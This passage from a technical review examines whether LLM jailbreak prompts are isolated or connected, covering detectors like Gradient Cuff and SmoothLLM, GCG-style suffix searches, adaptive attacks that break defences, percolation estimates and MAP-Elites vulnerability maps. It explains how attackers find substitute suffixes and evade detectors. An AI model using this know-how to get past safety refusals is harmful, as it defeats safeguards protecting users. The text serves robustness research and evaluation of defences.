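$$\phi(x) = 1 - p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses prompt $x$. The name can mislead, because the refusal loss is high when the model does *not* refuse, whereas the jailbreak loss is low when an attack works. Hu and colleagues estimate it by sampling $N$ responses and counting those that contain phrases such as "I'm sorry". The estimate, $f(x)$, is the share of responses without such a phrase.

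To see how refusal changes around a prompt, they drew two random directions $u$ and $v$ in embedding space and plotted

$$F(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} f\big(e(x) \oplus (\alpha u + \beta v)\big)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of the prompt's token embeddings, and $\oplus$ means adding the same shift to every token embedding. The set $X$ contains either benign prompts or harmful prompts with GCG suffixes. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. The surface was much steeper for the GCG prompts than for the benign ones.

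Gradient Cuff, their detector, uses this difference in two steps:

1. Sample ten responses to the prompt. If the model refuses in more than half of them, reject the prompt.
2. Otherwise, shift the embeddings in ten random directions $u_i$ and use the changes in $f$ to estimate the gradient, which measures how steep the surface is:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{f(e(x)\oplus \mu u_i) - f(e(x))}{\mu}\,u_i$$

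The detector rejects a prompt if the length of $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.02 and chose the threshold so that the detector would reject at most 5% of benign validation prompts.

The procedure takes up to 110 responses per prompt. The table shows the share of harmful prompts refused under Gradient Cuff and under SmoothLLM, which Hu and colleagues ran with 110 copies and 20% of the characters swapped. AutoDAN searches for prompts that read fluently, and TAP is related to PAIR. The last two attacks encode the request in Base64 or translate it into another language.

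| Attack | Llama 2: Gradient Cuff | Llama 2: SmoothLLM | Vicuna: Gradient Cuff | Vicuna: SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 93.2% | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| AutoDAN | 84.2% | 88.6% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 59.6% | 69.4% | 24.8% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| Base64 | 80.2% | 54.6% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Translation | 94.6% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 33.8% |
| Average | 88.3% | 76.3% | 74.3% | 41.3% |

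Gradient Cuff also refused 2.2% of benign test prompts on Llama 2 and 3.4% on Vicuna. The steepness test accounted for many of the attack refusals on Vicuna, where the first step alone refused only 29.6% of attacks on average.

The columns understate SmoothLLM's protection, because a prompt with a fifth of its characters swapped may be too garbled to produce a harmful answer even if the model doesn't refuse it. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, 23.5% of the attacks on Vicuna succeeded under SmoothLLM and 13.0% under Gradient Cuff, compared with 46.4% without a defence.

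According to the same judge, only 16.2% of the harmful prompts succeeded on undefended Llama 2. Most of the prompts in that model's columns were therefore failed jailbreaks, so their surroundings reveal little about the attack region. Vicuna's figures are more informative, but a steep refusal loss shows only that the prompt is near an edge, where a small shift can change whether the model refuses. The plot also averages over many prompts and covers two random directions, so it can't show whether a path leads from one attack to another.

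Detecting jailbreaks doesn't require knowing whether attacks are isolated or connected. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) treats detection as a statistical test, in which a measure such as steepness only has to separate harmful prompts from legitimate ones. Isolated attacks and attacks along the edge of one connected region could produce the same result on that test.

### Changes to weights

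The prompt can also stay fixed while the model changes. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, drew a random direction $d$, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and measured attack success for models with weights $\theta + \alpha d$. For plain harmful requests, the models kept refusing while $\alpha$ was small, then lost their safety abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the safe area a "safety basin". (It is an area in the space of weights and has nothing to do with the basins of high harm scores on a map of prompts.)

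Peng and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that GCG and PAIR had produced against Llama 2 and Vicuna, and ran them on versions of those models with slightly changed weights. Some of these versions resisted the prompts far better than the original models did.

Peng and colleagues' Llama 2 result comes from a tiny sample. The public collection they used listed six prompts as successful against that model, and only four worked when they tried them, a success rate of 67%. If three of those four stop working, the rate drops to 17%. They also point to particular changed models as safer, but with so few prompts, some models along a random line may look safer by chance. They saw the same pattern on Vicuna as on Llama 2.

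This experiment is weaker evidence for isolation than the other two. Changing the weights changes the loss of every prompt, so the whole attack region can shift. A prompt near an edge may then fall outside even if the region is as large and connected as before. Peng and colleagues tested existing prompts but did not test whether a new search would find different ones. To learn whether the region had shrunk or only moved, a researcher would have to attack the changed model again and compare how much effort the search takes.

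Changes inside a model can also help an attacker. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite 2026 research which found that compressing the intermediate results a model stores while it runs could silently destroy its safety training.

### Attacks that allow for the defence

The searches that produced all these attacks did not account for later changes to the prompt. A fairer test lets the attacker prepare for such changes. Robey and colleagues built a version of SmoothLLM that GCG could search against directly, and found that the resulting suffixes were no stronger against the real defence than ordinary GCG suffixes.

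Hu and colleagues modified GCG to favour suffixes that still work after a small random shift of the embeddings. On Vicuna, the median steepness fell from 876 to 636, still far above the detection threshold of 131, and the refusal rate barely changed (89.2% to 88.0%). Adapting PAIR cut the refusal rate on Vicuna much more, from 69.4% to 35.6%, but made no difference on Llama 2.

The failures of adapted GCG support the scattered view only if GCG would have found a sturdy suffix had one existed, which is doubtful. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, because small changes of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. With attacks tuned to each defence, they broke twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for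 the majority. These defences include special prompts and training on known attacks, which work differently from random disturbance, so the success rates don't carry over to SmoothLLM. But the results do show that a defence's success against a weak search reveals little about the attacks that remain.

Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker could get around changed weights by looking for prompts that work on both the original model and several changed versions, but they report no test of such prompts. The evidence on adapted attacks is therefore thin for all three kinds of disturbance, and it comes from models that were already old by 2026.

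### Why fragility does not prove isolation

Even if most random changes break a jailbreak prompt, it can still be connected to other jailbreaks, because connectedness requires only that a chain of working neighbours exists. Similarly, a random change to one letter of "cold" usually gives a non-word, but "cold" can still be turned into "warm" through "cord", "card" and "ward", changing one letter at a time.

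The difference grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose the attack region is a long, straight tube of radius $w$, and an attack on its central axis takes a random step of length $2w$. The step stays inside only if it points within 30 degrees of the axis, in either direction. A third of random steps do so in two dimensions and 13% in three. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one in $10^{30}$ do. An experimenter who relied on random steps would report an isolated point, even if the tube connected it to every other jailbreak.

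The character experiments are evidence against isolated points. If each random change has a 31% chance of breaking a suffix, 69% of suffixes still work after one change, but only about 2% still work after ten. A 95-character suffix drawn from an alphabet of 100 has 9,405 neighbours that differ in one character, and at a rate of 69%, about 6,500 of them still work. That rate is an average from a fitted curve, so some suffixes may be far more isolated than others. Still, a typical GCG suffix seems to have many working neighbours, and SmoothLLM defeats it by changing about ten characters at once. It is not known whether the neighbourhoods of two separate suffixes ever meet.

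The way researchers search for attacks also makes the attacks look fragile. A likely reason that GCG's suffixes break is that GCG lowers the loss at one exact suffix, and nothing in the search rewards a suffix whose neighbours also work. Early stopping matters too, because a search that starts from a refused prompt and stops at its first success ends within one step of a prompt that fails. But it can't be the main reason that GCG's suffixes break, since Robey and colleagues ran GCG for a fixed 500 steps, and PAIR's prompts are sturdier even though PAIR, like TAP, stops once a judging model gives the top score.

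Even a search that picked points from the region at random would mostly return points near an edge. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, 99.996% of the volume lies within 1% of the radius from the surface. Because most points in high-dimensional regions are close to an edge, finding attacks there doesn't show whether the region is large or small.

To tell a thin connected region from isolated points, a researcher has to choose the changes instead of leaving them all to chance:

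1. Start from a working suffix and try changes to single tokens until one leaves the attack working.
2. Move to the new suffix and repeat, preferring changes that lead further from the starting point.
3. Record how many positions differ from the original suffix when no further step can be found.

If suffixes are $k$-unstable, this walk can never reach a distance of $k$, but in a thin connected region it could continue until every token had changed. Walking towards a second suffix, found by an independent search, would test whether the two belong to one region. A walk might get stuck only because the search is poor, so the researcher would need a control, such as a model trained to answer only when the prompt contains one exact password.

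At each step, the researcher should also measure what share of random neighbours still work, which indicates how wide the region is there. If the walk goes far, an attacker can get around a block on the original suffix and its near-copies by using a suffix from farther along. SmoothLLM could still stop every suffix on the walk if most randomly changed copies of each one fail.

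## Whether connectivity carries over from images to text

Zhang and colleagues joined two jailbreak images by a low-loss path, but most jailbreaks are text, which doesn't vary smoothly. An image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. Rounding a point on the path to the nearest level moves each value by at most half a level, so a series of real images can follow the path very closely. But a continuous path between two different text suffixes has to pass through vectors that don't correspond to any token, and the real token nearest to such a vector may be far from it.

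The jailbreak loss could therefore stay near zero along the path even if the model refused every real string close to it. Conversely, two suffixes that differ in one token may both work even if the loss is high at the vectors between them. So whether a low-loss path exists in embedding space doesn't show whether a path exists through prompts that someone could send.

### From blended vectors to real tokens

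Researchers who search for jailbreaks face the same difficulty. Adjusting vectors smoothly is faster than swapping tokens one at a time, but each vector must eventually become a real token, which often makes the prompt less effective. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) calls this drop in performance the projection gap, a term it credits to 2023 work by Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues rounded the vectors to real tokens each time they measured the loss, so that the search could not rely on points between tokens. Cakar and colleagues found that this worked poorly for jailbreaks.

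Cakar and colleagues' own method, Soft-GCG, starts each of the 20 positions in the suffix as a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, then gradually shifts the weight onto a single token. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the final token strings did at least as well as those of ordinary GCG, and the search took 2.5 minutes instead of 81. On Google's Gemma 3 models, the success rate fell from 57.7% at 1 billion parameters to 33.6% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. The larger models may have had better safety training, and Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens also makes the search harder. Cakar and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

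These rates probably overstate how well the gap closes, because Cakar and colleagues counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In another of their experiments, a GCG suffix scored 76% by that count but 0% according to two classifiers that detect harmful content. Harmful requests with no suffix scored 39%.

Soft-GCG shows that a route through blends of tokens can end at a string someone can type. But it yields only that one string, not a chain of working strings leading to another jailbreak, so even a perfect version would not settle whether text jailbreaks are connected.

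### Counting neighbours

Defining a path as a series of single-token changes between real strings, each of them a working jailbreak, avoids the blends. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 20 × 31,999, or about 640,000, neighbours one step away. The network of all 20-token suffixes linked by these steps is a Hamming graph, and any two suffixes in it are at most 20 steps apart.

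Percolation theory, on which Vrabel and colleagues based their conjecture about images, can estimate how common working suffixes must be before they link up. Suppose each string works with probability $p$, independently of the others. A search can start from one working suffix, find its working neighbours, then theirs, and so on. If each suffix has fewer than one working neighbour on average, the search soon ends. If each has more than one, the search can continue almost indefinitely, and the separate chains merge into a giant cluster that contains a fixed share of all working suffixes. This suggests a threshold near $p = 1/640{,}000$.

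The exact theory gives a slightly different number. Sivakoff (2010), in *Emergence of a Giant Component in Random Site Subgraphs*, studied strings with a few positions, $d$, and a large number of possible symbols, $n$. When every position has the same number of symbols, the threshold is

$$p_c = \frac{1}{(d-1)\,n}$$

For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, the threshold is 1 in 608,000. The rough count gives 1 in 640,000 because it includes some strings twice. If a search reaches suffix B by changing the seventh token of suffix A, every other string made by changing B's seventh token is also a neighbour of A, so only the other 19 positions lead to new strings. *Expansion of percolation critical points for Hamming graphs* (2017) studies a different model, in which every string works but the links between neighbours break at random, and the threshold for that model is 1 in 640,000.

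*Large components in random induced subgraphs of n-cubes* (Reidys, 2007) covers the opposite case, very long strings over a two-symbol alphabet. There the threshold is one divided by the number of neighbours, as in the rough count.

Sivakoff's theorems also cover higher densities. They hold in the limit of a very large vocabulary, so the figures below are approximate.

| Share of strings that work | Structure, if success is independent |
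|---|---|
| Below 1 in 608,000 | Small clusters only |
| 1 in 304,000 | A giant cluster holds about 81% of working suffixes |
| Above 1 in 6,300 | Every working suffix is in the giant cluster or has no working neighbour |
| Above 1 in 3,200 | All working suffixes form one cluster |

There are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, so even at the threshold density of 1 in 304,000, about $10^{84}$ of them would work. They would still be hard to find, even if they were connected. If an attacker's suffix stopped working, about two of its 640,000 neighbours would work, and finding one by random search would take a few hundred thousand tries.

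### When neighbours behave alike

Success is not independent from string to string, because a model usually responds in a similar way to similar prompts. Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets, in *Percolation on fitness landscapes*, examined how such correlation changes the threshold. Their strings are genomes with two options at each position, and a working string is one that can survive. They measure correlation at distance $d$ as

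$$\rho(d) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[w(x), w(y)]_d}{\operatorname{var}(w)}$$

where $w$ is the fitness of a string, and $x$ and $y$ differ in $d$ positions.

In their first model, chance links some neighbours together, and linked strings share the same fate, so a whole group of them works or fails at once. Their formula, which they derived informally and checked with simulations, gives these thresholds:

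| Linked neighbours per string, on average | Density needed for a giant cluster, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | close to 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 |

A little correlation between strings helps connectivity, because each working string comes with a few others that also work. Once strings average more than one link each, the linked strings merge into a giant group that works or fails together. That group has only a small chance of working, and if it fails, a large share of all strings fails with it. Text jailbreaks could resemble either case. Working suffixes may come in clumps, but most random suffixes probably leave the model's refusal unchanged, as if they belonged to one giant group that fails.

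In a second model, a string fails only if it contains a forbidden pair of symbols, and the forbidden pairs are chosen at random. The surviving strings form a few clusters, most often a single one. For long strings, the probability of a single cluster is $\sqrt{(1-c)\,e^{c}}$, where $c$ rises from 0 to 1 with the number of forbidden pairs. This probability is 91% at $c = 0.5$ and still 50% at $c = 0.9$.

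This second model would suit jailbreaks if suffixes worked by default and certain combinations of characters spoiled them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's results suggest that GCG suffixes depend on a few critical characters, so they seem to fail by default and work only with certain combinations. Percolation theory therefore cannot settle the question for text unless someone measures how success is distributed over real strings.

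### The suffixes that one search discards

Some of that information comes from suffixes that GCG discards. At each step, GCG tries a batch of variants of its current suffix and continues from only the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, kept all the variants, 256 per step, and tested them on 30 harmful requests.

| | Llama 2 (7B) | Vicuna (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per search | 1,000 | 500 |
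| Success rate, lowest-loss suffix only | 20% | 93% |
| Success rate, all variants | 77% | 100% |
| Working suffixes per request with any success | 12,321 | 46,205 |
| Share of variants that worked, at least | 5% | 36% |

Many of the working variants had a higher loss than the one GCG kept, and some variants with a low loss failed. Liao and Sun attribute these failures to the first token of the target answer, which the model can assign a low probability even when the total loss is low. The model then starts with a refusal and continues to refuse.

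The working variants are also close together. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an update rule in which each variant replaces one token of the current suffix, so any two variants from the same step differ in at most two tokens. On Vicuna, an average step gave about 92 working variants. These fall into at most 20 groups by the position of the replaced token, and any two suffixes in the same group differ in only one token. If the current suffix also works, it joins all the groups into one cluster, because it is one token away from every variant.

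A success rate of 5% is far above the threshold of 1 in 608,000 for independent strings, but GCG doesn't choose its variants at random. In a common setup, also used in *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), it picks replacements from the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 0.8% of Llama 2's vocabulary. If Liao and Sun used the same setting and every replacement outside those 256 failed, about 1 neighbour in 2,600 would still work, which is more than 200 times the threshold.

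Mu and colleagues found less room to change the suffix when they deleted tokens instead of replacing them. On average, their method could remove only 4.1% of the tokens in a 20-token GCG suffix, which is less than one token. This is partly because the method restores a token if deleting it raises the loss at all, even when the attack would still succeed. Deletion also offers only one alternative per position, compared with 31,999 for replacement.

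Working prompts can be common even around requests that no search has optimised. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reports that random character changes and random inserted strings raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 11 to 21% on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. The density of jailbreaks must therefore be well above the threshold around some requests, though it may be close to zero around others.

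All of these figures, like the experiments with changed characters, describe the surroundings of particular prompts, so they do not show whether the surroundings of one jailbreak connect to those of another.

Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a small network on 1,686 GCG suffixes made for three models, then used it to generate new suffixes against a fourth, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. A single generated suffix succeeded for 5% of requests, while at least one in a batch of 100 succeeded for 96%. They infer that successful suffixes come from a broad region of the generator's latent space, the space of vectors it turns into suffixes.

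The improvement shows that the suffixes differ in effect, since 100 copies of one suffix would have stayed near 5%. If each had an independent 5% chance, a batch of 100 would succeed 99.4% of the time, close to the observed rate. But many small, separate patches of latent space could produce the same result as one broad region. Even a smooth path through latent space might change many tokens at once when the generator turns it into text.

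### Broad search against deep search

If GCG's runs end in separate low-loss areas, starting several short runs should work better than continuing one long run. Xiao and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They made ten runs of 30 steps from the same starting suffix, then continued the four most promising for 50 steps each. GCG's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose to 78.7%, from 43.7% with a single run of the same total length, 500 steps. Xiao and colleagues conclude that deep search can miss promising regions.

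Part of the gain came from better selection. The usual loss averages over all training requests, so Xiao and colleagues added a measure that concentrates on the hardest ones. They used it to decide which runs to continue and which suffix to keep at the end. Using it for only one of these decisions gave a success rate of 55.0% or 65.2%, depending on the decision.

Barriers between low-loss areas could explain the rest of the gain, but so could limited sampling. Each step tried 128 variants, or 0.02% of a suffix's neighbours, so a run could easily miss an open route to a better suffix. Other searches stall in a similar way. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes a random search on Gemma 7B that worked best with 25-token suffixes and worse with longer ones, even though extra tokens give the search more options. The paper attributes this partly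 to a complex loss landscape and partly to long suffixes leading the model off topic.

Xiao and colleagues' ten runs start from the same suffix and change one token per step under ordinary GCG, so a chain of at most 60 single-token changes joins the results of any two short runs. But that chain passes through the starting suffix, which presumably doesn't work as a jailbreak. Xiao and colleagues did not look for a chain that stays at low loss, so the ten results could lie in ten separate areas or in one winding region.

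### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the loss along a path between two text jailbreaks. It could be done on an open-weight model with two 20-token suffixes, A and B, that independent searches have found for the same harmful request:

1. Build all the mixtures that take each token from either A or B. There are $2^{20}$ of them, about a million, and every direct route from A to B runs through them. Testing them all would take about as many evaluations as four of Liao and Sun's searches on Llama 2, and it would identify the direct route with the lowest peak exactly.
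2. If every direct route crosses a barrier, allow detours through other tokens. Search outwards from both suffixes, always continuing from the string with the lowest loss so far, until the two searches meet. The highest loss on the resulting path is an upper limit on the barrier.
3. Repeat this for many pairs and several thresholds, using a judge's harm score as well as the loss.

Some token sequences change when a person types them out, because the tokenizer splits the text into different tokens, so a researcher would have to exclude those sequences.

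Two suffixes that differ in all 20 positions have $20!$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, direct routes between them, each passing through 19 mixtures. If each mixture worked independently with probability $p$, the expected number of open routes, meaning those where all 19 mixtures work, would be $20!\,p^{19}$. This exceeds one when $p$ is above about 11%. Comparing the real number of open routes with this estimate would show whether working mixtures form paths more often than chance predicts.

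The researcher could also measure how quickly the correlation between prompts' performance fades with distance. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for prompts for ordinary tasks, which groups pairs of prompts by the distance between their embeddings and fits the curve $\rho(d) = e^{-d/a}$. A larger $a$ means that the correlation extends further. Computing the correlation directly is simpler, but it can give spurious negative values when prompts cluster by strategy, as jailbreaks may well do. The fitted curve avoids this only because it can never fall below zero, so it would also hide any real negative correlation.

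Whether connectivity carries over to text may depend on the request. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). Each suffix was optimized on a single request, yet most worked for at least 2% of 741 harmful instructions. The attack regions for different requests therefore overlap, but a path that works for one request could fail for another. Rajput and Subramanyam measure a suffix by the share of requests for which it succeeds, and researchers could use that measure to test whether broadly effective suffixes are connected.

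Readable jailbreaks, such as those PAIR produces, vary in length, so paths between them would need insertions and deletions as well as replacements. A study would have to state which edits it allows.

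## What maps of model behaviour show

Counting the edits between jailbreak prompts is awkward when they vary in length and share few words. Munshi and colleagues instead place each prompt on a map according to how indirect the request is and how much authority it claims, and record how harmful the model's answers are at each place. They conclude that a model's weaknesses form extended regions rather than isolated points. But their map keeps only the prompt that produced the most harmful answer at each place, which can make scattered successes look like one solid region.

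### How the mapping works

The map is a grid of 25 by 25 cells. To fill it, Munshi and colleagues use MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It looks for the best solution for every combination of chosen features, such as the fastest robot for each height and weight. For jailbreaks, the "best" prompt is the one that gets the most harmful answer:

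1. Start with 100 seed prompts that cover a range of harms.
2. Pick a prompt from the grid and alter it. Half the time, the alteration moves the prompt along one of the two axes. Otherwise it rephrases the prompt, swaps some of its nouns, adds a suffix or blends it with another prompt.
3. Send the new prompt to the target model. One language model scores the prompt's position on the map, and judge models score the answer's harm.
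4. If the prompt's cell is empty, or holds a prompt with a lower harm score, store the new prompt there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat 15,000 times.

Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, rate each answer from 0 to 1 in ten categories, including violence, fraud and malware. The harm score of a prompt $p$ is its highest rating in any category $c$:

$$Q(p) = \max_{c}\ \text{JudgeScore}_c(p)$$

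Cells with a score above 0.5 are red, and a basin is a contiguous patch of red cells.

### Maps of three models

| Model | Filled cells (of 625) | Red cells | Average harm score | Highest harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The explored part of the map for Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, is almost solid red, and Munshi and colleagues describe it as a single massive basin. The map for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is fragmented. Its red cells cluster where requests are direct and along the edge where prompts claim the most authority, but safe cells are mixed in among them. A small move on the map can switch the model between refusing and complying. Even if every cell is accurate, only one of the three maps shows a single large region.

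GPT-5-Mini's highest score of exactly 0.50 looks like an effect of the scoring. PAIR and TAP also peaked at 0.50 against this model, as did GCG against GPT-OSS-20B. The judges give both a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence score. If the two count equally, an answer the judges call safe can never score above 0.50. In that case, GPT-5-Mini's average of 0.47 would not mean its answers were almost half harmful.

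### A hundred prompts per cell

A red cell means that at least one prompt there succeeded, but it doesn't show how many would. For example, a grid might have 625 cells with 100 possible prompts in each, and a search might try them all. Suppose 95 prompts in every cell work against model A, while only one per cell works against model B, and that one fails if a single word is changed. Both maps would show one basin covering the whole grid. But an attacker whose prompt stops working would have 94 substitutes in the same cell against model A and none against model B.

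The successes don't have to be spaced so evenly. For example, each prompt could work with the same small probability, independently of all the others.

| Share of prompts that work | Expected red cells (of 625) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 |
| 0.5% | 246 |
| 1% | 396 |
| 2% | 542 |
| 5% | 621 |

The map reaches the percolation threshold of about 59% red cells, where one cluster starts to span it, when only 0.9% of prompts work.

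The real maps come from fewer prompts per cell. With 15,000 attempts, the search averaged 38 prompts per filled cell on Llama-3-8B and 66 on GPT-OSS-20B. If it had spread them evenly and each had succeeded or failed independently, success rates of about 7% and 1.5% would have been enough to produce the observed shares of red cells. The search actually builds on earlier prompts and spreads its attempts unevenly, so these rates don't estimate the models' real weakness. But they show that a map can be almost solid red even if the model refuses most of the prompts in every cell.

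Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) compare the two kinds of map in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They tested an attack that teaches the model a simple code and then makes the request in that code. They used six settings for how much the code changes and six numbers of teaching examples, which gives a grid of 36 cells. In each cell, they recorded the success rate on the same 100 harmful requests.

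| Model | Cells with at least one success | Cells with over 50% success | Average success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 5 | 15.9% | 81% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12 | 1 | 7.1% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0 | 2.7% | 17% |

If one success were enough to turn a cell red, each model would have a single connected red patch, covering more than half of the grid for Mistral-7B and a third for the other two. If more than half of the attempts in a cell had to succeed, Mistral-7B's patch would shrink to five cells and Llama-3.1-8B's would disappear. The code changes no letters in those five cells, so they would be red because Mistral-7B often answers undisguised requests.

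### Lucky answers

A language model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Munshi and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which allows such variation, and their algorithm scores each new prompt only once. A prompt that succeeds by luck therefore takes over its cell until a higher-scoring prompt replaces it.

Robotics researchers have met the same problem. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, note that noisy scoring can produce "illusory" collections, in which many solutions are worse than they seemed. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) retested solutions that MAP-Elites had kept on a simulated walking task and found that they had scored well only by luck.

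A map can lose most of its entries when they are retested. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), MAP-Elites filled a map with 2,937 robot behaviours after testing each one once. When the researchers tested each behaviour 20 more times and rebuilt the map, only 823 remained. Jailbreak maps may shrink less because a prompt's position depends on its text, not on the model's answer. In robotics, noise can also move a behaviour to a different cell, where a better one may replace it.

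Many jailbreak prompts succeed in some tests and fail in others. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how often each of 3,212 prompts succeeded on twelve models. Only 4.7% succeeded at least nine times in ten on every model, and 6.7% succeeded at most one time in ten on every model. The other 89% worked some of the time, or worked well on some models but not on others.

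Keeping the worst result also magnifies the judges' mistakes. If they wrongly called 1% of safe answers harmful, a perfectly safe model tested with 38 prompts per cell would still have about 32% of its cells marked red. GPT-5-Mini's map is evidence against an error rate that high, since none of its roughly 15,000 answers scored above 0.50. The judges may make more mistakes on the other two models if those models more often give partial or muddled answers, which are harder to classify than refusals.

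### What neighbouring cells have in common

Two adjacent red cells may hold prompts that are alike only in their scores for indirectness and authority. The harm score is the highest score across ten categories, so one cell can hold a request about fraud and the next a request about self-harm. A path between these cells does not stay within one attack region, because the two prompts seek different answers. Mouret and Clune also point out that the solution in a cell may descend from one in a distant cell, so solutions in neighbouring cells may not be closely related.

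In other fields, though, the best solutions in different cells often share much of the same underlying recipe even when they behave differently, according to *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* (2020). *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) measures how similar they are and how widely they spread through the space of possible solutions. Its examples range in similarity from 0.45 to 0.97, so neither strong nor weak similarity can be assumed. Munshi and colleagues could likewise check whether their stored prompts in adjacent cells are more alike in wording and topic than those in distant cells. Some resemblance is likely, because half of their alterations shift an existing prompt along an axis.

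The choice of axes determines which prompts are neighbours on the map. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* also maps jailbreaks with MAP-Elites, but its axes are strategy type and encoding method. These categories have no natural order, so rearranging the rows could join two red patches or split one.

A map with two axes can also leave out features that matter. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often when they make a request seem legitimate or ask for a structured answer than when they only change the request's surface form. Munshi and colleagues' claimed-authority axis partly captures apparent legitimacy, but neither of their axes captures answer format.

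In all three maps, the harm score changes abruptly in narrow bands at particular levels of claimed authority. On Llama-3-8B, the safer bands lie at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Munshi and colleagues infer that models have thresholds at which a claim of authority starts to affect their behaviour, but the scoring of positions may explain the bands instead.

However, each row of the grid is only 0.04 wide, and a language model asked for a score between 0 and 1 may give round numbers more often than others. If it gave only multiples of 0.05, no prompt would land in the four rows just below 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If it usually did so, those rows would get few prompts, and so fewer chances for one to succeed. Three of the four rows are close to the safer bands on Llama-3-8B. Listing the raw authority scores would show whether this happened.

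### How the search shapes the map

Different searches produce different maps of the same model. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites filled 227 with the same number of attempts. But only 73 of PAIR's cells (18%) were red, compared with 64% of MAP-Elites' cells. Munshi and colleagues take this as a sign that MAP-Elites is better at finding weaknesses. It also means that the 64% depends on the search as well as the model. If the two maps were combined, keeping the worse result in each cell, between 27% and 55% of the filled cells would be red, depending on how much the maps overlap.

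Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no solution exists there or because the search failed to find one. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 168 more cells than MAP-Elites did, so at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left blank must be reachable. A blank cell therefore can't count as safe. Neither can a cell where every attempt has failed, since GCG filled 217 cells on the same model without finding a jailbreak, while MAP-Elites and PAIR both found some.

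Munshi and colleagues report that GCG covered 7.2% of the grid on Llama-3-8B, which is 45 cells, but they also report 173 red cells for it. At least one of these figures must be wrong.

Search methods can differ even more in their results on newer systems. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) looked for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Its search method succeeded in 16 to 54% of tests against agents built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, while three other methods succeeded in at most 0.7%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the *ASPIRE* method also chose the user's request, whereas two of the others could change only the hidden instruction. But a map based on the other three methods alone would have shown almost no weaknesses.

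### What a better map would record

The most useful addition would be a success rate for each cell. A researcher would generate, say, 100 new prompts for each cell by a fixed procedure and sample several answers to each. If $p_i$ is the share of successful answers to prompt $i$, the cell's rate is

$$s = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i$$

The prompts have to be new because a search such as MAP-Elites builds on the most harmful prompts it has already found, so reusing its prompts would overestimate the cell's success rate. If none of the 100 new prompts in a cell ever worked, the share of working prompts there would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. With 100 prompts per cell and ten answers per prompt, a 10-by-10 grid needs 100,000 answers and a 25-by-25 grid needs 625,000, about 40 times as many as Munshi and colleagues used.

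Some work from 2026 records success rates instead of worst cases. Maple and colleagues report a rate for every cell and recommend publishing the average alongside the best result, as well as the share of requests that succeed in at least one cell. On Mistral-7B that share was 100%, while the best single cell had a success rate of only 81%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) estimates a probability of success for each rewording of a prompt, then averages them. Neither study places prompts on axes such as indirectness and authority.

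The map for agents by He and colleagues separates confirmed weaknesses from partial, failed and untested ones. It also records counts, such as hidden text reaching a certain tool in two of four tests. They want developers to learn whether a case is an isolated exploit or part of a broader vulnerable region, but their map groups cases by consequence, method and location, not by how easily one attack turns into another.

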